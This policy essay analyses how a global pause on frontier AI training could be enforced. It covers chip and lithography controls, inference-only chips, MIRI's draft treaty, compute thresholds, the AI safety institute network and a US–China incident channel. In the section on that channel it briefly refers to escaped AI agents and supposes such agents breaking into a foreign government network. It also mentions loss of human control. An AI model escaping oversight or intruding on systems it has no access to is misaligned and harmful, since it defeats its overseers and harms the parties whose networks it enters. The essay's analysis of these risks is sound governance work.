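Congressional investigators reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought about $38 billion of chipmaking equipment from the five largest suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Most of these sales were legal, because many restrictions apply only to certain factories or buyers.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would give allied governments a few months to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. It could pressure the Dutch company ASML, for example, because ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. But a government that gave in to such a threat might be less willing to help with a halt later.

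The Trump administration has also tried a friendlier approach. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed at the first meeting. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part but did not sign. The United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India joined early in 2026.

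The declaration is meant to help members build more AI infrastructure with less dependence on China. It is not binding and does not require them to stop producing or selling anything. A halt would need the same officials to cooperate for nearly the opposite purpose.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a plan to stop frontier training for about ten years. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, call it a hardwired pause in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making "inference-only" chips. Inference is using a finished model, for example to answer a question.

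Training, unlike inference, requires a chip to work backwards from the model's errors to calculate how each weight should change. The new chips would restrict the operations needed for this, and some might have an approved model's weights built permanently into the circuits. While factories increased production of these chips, inspectors would register the older ones and check that nobody was using them for training. Governments would then phase out the older chips, though scientists could still use some for declared research at internationally supervised sites.

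At least one company, the Toronto startup Taalas, already makes a chip of this kind. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes its HC1, which has Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model etched into it. Taalas claims the chip runs the model 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but nobody has published independent tests. The model has only eight billion parameters, yet it fills an 815-square-millimetre chip, close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in one piece. At the same density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips.

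Customers would also have to replace etched chips whenever they wanted a better model. Eichengreen and his co-authors answer that this matters less during a pause, because models would go out of date more slowly.

Inference-only chips that can load different models would be more flexible but less secure. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, so a lab could do that part on the new chips and use a small number of old ones to update the weights. To prevent this, the new chips would have to reject any unapproved model. Holliday said in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that designers could include such a lock.

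Fithian, a statistician, argued in the same interview that cheating on the scale of a frontier run would be hard to hide. By his estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Anyone cheating at that scale would have to divert that many chips from paying customers without being noticed.

The authors acknowledge several weaknesses. American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience for a ten-year agreement. Inspectors would need a nearly complete count of existing chips and close supervision of factories, and Fithian says the tools for checking how chips are used are still in development. Companies whose models had already been approved could become monopolists unless governments regulated them. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political will.

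### MIRI's draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would leave existing chips in use but limit how much computing goes into training:

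| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

Training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times as much computing as the first limit allows. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university department could own a cluster large enough to need monitoring.

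The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, which could later admit other powers. Members would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and would track new ones from the factory onward. They would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, because better methods would let a lab do more with the computing power it was still allowed.

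Members would first refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the coalition. If one of those countries still pursued superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. The draft compares this with past interventions against nuclear programmes. Each member would have to help with reasonable measures against non-members, or at least not obstruct them. If the Netherlands joined, for example, it could not let ASML keep selling chipmaking equipment to a country that had refused to join.

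Scher and colleagues expect that once the United States and China join the treaty, most other governments will follow in return for security and access to AI for permitted uses. But they admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers. They see no political will for the full agreement yet, so they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

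### Chips in return for safeguards

Governments could also offer chips as a reward for restraint. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe outlined an AI version. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe AI with one another, and use their control of the chip supply to stop non-members from undermining the arrangement.

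The United States already attaches conditions to some chip sales. In November 2025 it allowed G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Those conditions were mainly meant to keep China from getting the chips. For a halt, buyers would also have to promise not to use the chips for banned training runs, and let others check that they complied.

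Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, group the checks by whether they establish where a chip is, who uses it or what it is used for. A common proposal for checking location is to time a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, a bill that AI Central dates to March 2026, would require tracking technology in chips.

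A location check can show that a chip is still in Abu Dhabi, but not whether it is training a model there. Avellar and Grunewald cover only methods that governments could introduce in about a year, so governments would need to start well before a halt. As in the Johor example, sellers would lose much of their leverage once they had delivered the chips. Some researchers therefore want chips to require a regularly renewed licence, so that sellers could disable them remotely. Few governments would want to depend on computers that a foreign supplier could turn off.

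### Whether allies would act without China

The hardwired pause and the MIRI agreement both assume that China takes part. Fithian told Nautilus that if either the United States or China refused to pause, the other countries could still slow that country down a lot, but that getting it to agree would be far easier than forcing it to stop. He said China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components.

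The allies could therefore gradually reduce Chinese chip production by refusing to sell parts to Chinese factories or service their machines. In the earlier example of China's chip stock, halving Chinese output on top of a ban on foreign chips left China with about 16% fewer chips after two years, but still more than it started with.

China could retaliate, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmaking equipment needs. In October 2025 it announced licensing requirements for foreign goods containing even tiny amounts of some Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny of advanced chips. After Trump and Xi met, it suspended the rules for a year. The same autumn, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch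 suspended their takeover order within weeks.

That episode suggests that the Netherlands would struggle to sustain a stoppage against China alone for long. The allies might be more willing if the United States had halted its own labs first, since they could tell voters and companies that they were not just protecting American firms from competition.

Companies in these countries would still lose business. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 3% and those of the Japanese investor SoftBank fell 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). A hardwired pause would be easier for TSMC and ASML to accept than a stop to all production, because factories would still make inference chips. South Korea might object more strongly. The HC1, an inference-only chip, needs no high-bandwidth memory, and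 if other such chips didn't need it either, SK Hynix and Samsung would lose one of their most profitable products.

China also does not seem ready to join. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reported on 3 December that Chinese researchers were rejecting calls for a slowdown and preferred targeted safeguards. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the United States should pause AI research anyway, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States restart development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead could last.

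Scher and colleagues think that without enforcement elsewhere, even a US–Chinese agreement might last only a couple of years before another country caught up. Allied suppliers could probably lengthen that period considerably, because few other countries make advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

### When training runs become too small to police

Better training methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous training run needs. Barten and Koopmanschap, in *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), ask whether every policy has a "breakdown point", a size below which governments can no longer find and stop a run.

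If a dangerous capability takes C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes:

C / gᵗ

Scher and colleagues use three for g. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates from three to 60. Suppose the capability takes 10²⁷ operations today. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a cluster of 16 running at 40% of peak speed performs about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year.

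| Yearly fall in computing needed | Below MIRI's ban of 10²⁴ after | Possible on 16 H100s in a year after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 7.7 years |
| 10 times | 3.0 years | 3.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the limits would stop working within eight years, but MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. The hardwired pause has the same problem. If the computing needed for a training run fell threefold every year, after ten years it would be about 59,000 times lower, and someone could use two chips to repeat a run that now takes 100,000. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

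If a halt slowed progress so that the number of chips required fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the same run would still need about 1,700 chips after a decade. That would make inspectors' work much easier, but only if the halt stopped most research into better methods.

MIRI would try to do that with its research ban. Barnett thinks governments could interview the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier. He warns, however, that some might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that AI systems might eventually do the research themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to look for banned research in what AI models read and write. This works only on monitored chips, and running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to cover almost every cluster to be confident of catching banned research.

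Governments could also lower the limits as methods improved. But each reduction would subject more people to inspection, until the rules covered ordinary home computers. Barnett adds that states expecting a halt might stockpile chips, as Chinese factories seem to have done with ASML's machines in 2023.

Controls on production might last longer than monitoring of existing chips. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an earlier proposal to stop making advanced AI chips, points out that a data centre is easier to hide than a chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten say that smaller training runs would make it easier to steal enough chips, for instance during transport, but they see no size at which production controls would fail completely. They also suggest tracking chipmaking equipment. These measures would not help against someone who already had enough chips.

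### How a member could leave

The NPT allows a state to leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. A country that left an AI agreement might need far less time to develop what the agreement had prohibited.

Suppose a member of MIRI's coalition has 100,000 Blackwell chips in a monitored data centre. If it expelled the inspectors and began training, it would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. It could then complete the 116-day run from the earlier examples. If it gave three months' notice and waited until the notice expired to begin training, the other members would have time to threaten sanctions first. But if it began on the day it gave notice, most of the run would be over by the time the notice expired.

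The coalition would treat a country that left like any other non-member. It would stop selling the country chips and could disrupt its data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that if countries keep their existing chips, the coalition might not have enough time to respond. If members instead dismantled existing chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI.

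*AI breakout time* proposes designing a pause around the time a country would need to build dangerous AI after breaking the rules. Its model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The essay attributes the deal's collapse to politics and supports its design. But the United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. A long warning period does not help much if the country expected to enforce the agreement leaves it.

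The hardwired pause would give more warning once the old chips were gone. A country that left would have to get factories to make training chips again, wait about three months for the first wafers, package them and then train the model. The United States has some advanced factories, including a TSMC plant in Arizona, but they still rely on foreign machines and parts.

A supplier country could also leave. If Taiwan withdrew, TSMC could start making training chips again with the machines it already had. The Netherlands could respond by stopping ASML's maintenance, and production would probably fall within months. If the Netherlands left, Germany could withhold Zeiss's mirrors and the United States could withhold the light sources made in San Diego. ASML could then build few new machines, but it could repair old ones until its spare parts ran out.

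## Relaying a halt through the network of AI safety institutes

A country that supplies chips could help enforce a halt, but only after its government accepted that there was a danger. Another government would usually have to discover the danger first and convince the rest. Nine countries and the European Commission already have offices that test advanced AI models and compare their methods, so one office could warn the others. But most of these offices can only advise their governments, and no agreement requires one office to act on what another finds.

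### The members and their joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began at a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members came from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". They confirmed the change after a meeting in San Diego and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names that year. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a later meeting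 in Seoul, held to continue the members' work on shared guidance for testing models.

The institutes' joint tests have mostly shown how hard it is for separate teams to get the same result. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested how well Meta's Llama 3.1 405B handled general knowledge and several languages, and whether it invented facts. Small differences in how the teams ran a test could change the scores. In a second exercise, several institutes tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A third, in 2025, covered AI agents, including their hacking skills. The institutes did not have to decide in any of these exercises whether a model was too dangerous to train.

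UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) does not list China among the network's members. Several Chinese organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, but it is a group of existing bodies rather than a single government office with its own testers.

### What the members can order

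In their mission statement, the network's members call themselves "technical organisations" that help governments understand the risks of AI and suggest solutions. They planned to run joint tests and share some results. The statement is not a treaty, and it gives no member authority over a developer or another member.

A member institute can order a halt only if its own country's law allows it. The British institute belongs to the science ministry and has no statutory powers, so it could not stop even London-based Google DeepMind. Its American counterpart, CAISI, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI's parent agency, the Commerce Department, cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it did so under export law.

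The exception is the European Commission, whose AI Office both belongs to the network and enforces the AI Act. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU whether the warning comes from the UK, the Commission's scientific panel or a newspaper.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a treaty that would give the institutes' findings legal force. Its founder, Otto Barten, and two co-authors set out the details a year later. The version in Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would work as follows:

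1. The institutes set a computing threshold and revise it over time.
2. A developer training a model above the threshold must allow audits during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Public auditors get access to the model's inner workings as well as its answers.
3. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.
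4. If they decide that it does, the signatory states must ensure that its development pauses.

Private auditors would check each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. The treaty would cover military models as well as civilian ones. Scholefield and colleagues think it would need both the United States and China to work.

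The paper reviews proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, but does not choose one. A threshold of 10²¹ would require the institutes to audit many small models, while one of 10²⁵ would have missed DeepSeek's V3.

The third step is the weakest. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes demand a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model's risks stay below a set limit. They cite nuclear power as a precedent. The US nuclear regulator aims to keep damage to a reactor's core to less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate that frequency from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable failure rates for loss of control over an AI model.

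The paper is also unclear about who has to prove what. It calls for the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only when they determine that the model does pose one. For many models, the institutes could be unable to establish either. Luca Righetti, a researcher the paper cites, wants tests, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps amateurs make a bioweapon, that are realistic enough for a bad result to persuade any policymaker. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, would make the developer prove that its model is safe. Their rule is better suited to a danger that testers might miss, but they concede that developers cannot yet fully explain how their models reach conclusions.

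Nor does the paper fix how many institutes must agree. Suppose that three of them test the same model independently. Each has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 5% chance of wrongly condemning a safe one:

| Institutes that must object | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 94% | 14% |
| Two | 65% | 0.7% |
| All three | 22% | 0.01% |

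Real institutes share methods and would make some of the same mistakes, so the differences between the rules would be smaller. But a government that feared losing its AI industry to false alarms would still want unanimity, and that rule would let most of the dangerous models in this example pass.

In practice, three institutes might not all get to test the same model. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. The United States would then depend on a Chinese institute to judge Chinese labs, and China would depend on CAISI to judge American ones.

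The 2024 and 2025 versions also differ on which labs have to stop. In the 2024 version, each signatory would halt all potentially unsafe training within its borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. In the 2025 version, the pause would apply only to the model that the institutes had judged. If they ruled against a Californian model, a French lab with a similar one could continue until they ruled on its model too. The 2025 version is easier to justify to a court, but a halt would spread from one country to another much more slowly.

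### Other ways to raise an alarm

Other schemes would pass a warning through companies, a new international body or a direct line between governments. A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would have an international organisation certify countries that enforce its standards. Certified countries would restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would set a computing limit, which its members would review in Geneva at least once a year.

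| Scheme | Who decides | On what evidence | Response abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Developers or a shared auditor | A failed test for dangerous capabilities | Developers of similar models pause when they hear of it |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The institutes | Audits during training | States pause the model, with no stated deadline |
| Trager's certification | An international organisation | A country's record of enforcement | Trade restrictions, probably after months or years |
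| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | The member states | Advances in training methods | A lower limit for everyone, usually once a year |
| US–China incident channel | The government whose model is involved | A serious incident | The other government hears quickly but need not act |

Coordinated pausing could be the fastest scheme because the warning goes straight to the people running the training, but a lab that had not joined could ignore it. Trager's scheme could put pressure on such a lab's government, but a training run might finish before the trade restrictions took effect.

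### How countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

Civil aviation already has a system for sending safety warnings across borders, and governments tested it in March 2019. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, less than five months after another 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189. In both cases, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor.

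| Date in 2019 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China | Orders its airlines to stop flying the plane by 6 pm |
| 11 March | United States | Tells other countries that the plane is airworthy |
| 12 March | European Union | Suspends flights in Europe from 7 pm UTC |
| 13 March | Canada | Bans the plane |
| 13 March | United States | Grounds the plane |

China grounded the plane within a day of the crash, and Indonesia did so on the same day as China. Singapore, Australia and Britain acted before the EU, which took two and a half days. The United States, where Boeing had designed the plane, took three and a half days and was the last country with a large fleet to ground it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed its mind after seeing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that made the two flights look alike.

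The duties to notify come from annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under Annex 13, the country where a plane crashes must quickly tell the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it. Under Annex 8, the country of design must send essential safety information to every country that has told it that planes of that type are on its register. Those countries must either adopt the information or assess it and take appropriate action.

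The FAA did its duty after the first crash by issuing an emergency directive in November 2018 on what pilots should do if the sensor failed. The directive did not ground the plane, and foreign authorities let it keep flying. They received the warning on time but relied too much on the judgement of the country that had certified the plane.

In March 2019, aviation authorities in other countries stopped relying on the FAA's judgment of the Boeing 737 MAX. Each could ground the planes on its own register and close its airspace to foreign ones without permission from the FAA or the UN's aviation agency. Each also decided for itself when to lift its ban. The FAA did so in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021. China approved the plane's return in December 2021, but its airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

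In 2019, the United States grounded the 737 MAX after China, the EU and Canada had done so. AI regulators would find it harder to act in that order. China could ground about a quarter of the world's 737 MAX planes because its own airlines flew them. If China, the EU and Canada banned a Californian model, they could stop people from using it within their borders, but only the United States could order the developer to stop training it.

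The aviation authorities also had better evidence. Americans had some reason to suspect China's motives, because it was in a trade war with the United States and was developing a rival plane. But everyone could see that two nearly new planes of the same type had crashed soon after take-off. A failed test of an AI model might leave nothing for the public to see.

### A warning from London

Suppose the British institute tests the power-grid model before its release and confirms the danger. The Californian developer stops training. The institute believes other labs are close to the same capability, and it sends its findings to the rest of the network.

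| Capital | Who would have to act | What they could do under current law |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | The president or commerce secretary | Restrict foreigners' access to a model through export controls |
| Brussels | The European Commission | Restrict a model's sale in the EU |
| Tokyo | The cabinet and ministries | Investigate a developer and advise it to stop |
| Beijing | The Cyberspace Administration or the party leadership | Block a public service, or put pressure on the lab directly |

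In Washington, CAISI would probably repeat the test and report to the commerce secretary. He could send export letters to OpenAI and Google within hours, but the letters would not stop Americans from training models. To stop the training, the president would have to persuade the companies or get a new law from Congress. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He could easily see a warning from a British office as that kind of regulation.

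The AI Office in Brussels could treat the British report as a reason to investigate Mistral. But Britain has left the EU, so the report would have no formal status under the AI Act, and it would concern a different company's model. The Commission would need evidence about Mistral's own model, and even then it could restrict sales but probably not training.

Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but not fine them. Japanese companies often follow such guidance, so a lab such as Sakana might pause voluntarily. If it refused, the government would have to ask parliament for a stronger law while the lab kept training.

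**Beijing.** The institute would have no counterpart in the network to call, so the Foreign Office might have to pass on the warning. Chinese officials would struggle to check it, because the model would be unreleased and leading American developers do not sell to China. If the officials believed the warning, they could act faster than any of the other three. The Manus case suggests that they would not have to wait for a formal ruling, and a lab in Hangzhou would probably obey a private instruction to stop.

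A dispute over the test could delay all four capitals. In June, Anthropic answered the government's claims about Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could do the same things. A developer in Paris or Hangzhou could argue that the Californian model had a flaw that its own did not. If the capitals repeated the test one after another, and each took two weeks, the last would finish after eight weeks. By then, a lab that began a 116-day training run when London sent its warning would be almost halfway through. If all four tested at once, they could finish in two weeks, but their results might not agree.

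Governments could avoid some of that delay by choosing the test in advance and saying what each would do if a model failed it. The network could write such a test now without new powers, but its members would need authority from their legislatures to act on the result.

They might also doubt the motive for the warning. Chinese commentators dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, while Trump says that China wants to stop American progress, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Britain is a more neutral messenger than either country, but it is a close American ally and depends on American developers for access to their models. Beijing would be more likely to believe the warning if it could see American labs stopping first.

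### The US–China channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington. US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

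The White House afterwards published a fact sheet with two commitments, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The United States and China had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and would hold the next exchange by November. They had also agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry announced the same two commitments but called the technology AI.

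Neither commitment requires anyone to stop anything. In a November speech, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each country would use the channel to tell the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The power-grid finding might not qualify, because it came from a test in which nobody was harmed. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line.

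The channel seems better suited to a case like OpenAI's escaped agents. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese government network, Washington could use the channel to explain that the breach was an accident and not an attack. That would be valuable, but it would not require Chinese labs to stop training.

The dialogue could do more to support a halt, because Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. If American and Chinese testers used the same methods, Beijing would have less reason to reject an American test result. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow such talks, but Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

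Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reported that Trump said the next day that he and Xi would create some joint safety mechanisms, but he does not seem to have said what they were. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so it is hard to imagine him recommending a halt because of a Chinese warning.

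By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working or that the dialogue had held a separate meeting. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have been the exchange promised for November.

The two countries' military talks suggest that the details could take a long time to work out. Their armed forces are still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

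Even a finished channel may fail when the governments need it. In August 2022 China suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it 15 months later but rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. If the British institute made its discovery during a similar dispute, Chinese officials might first learn of the American halt from the news.
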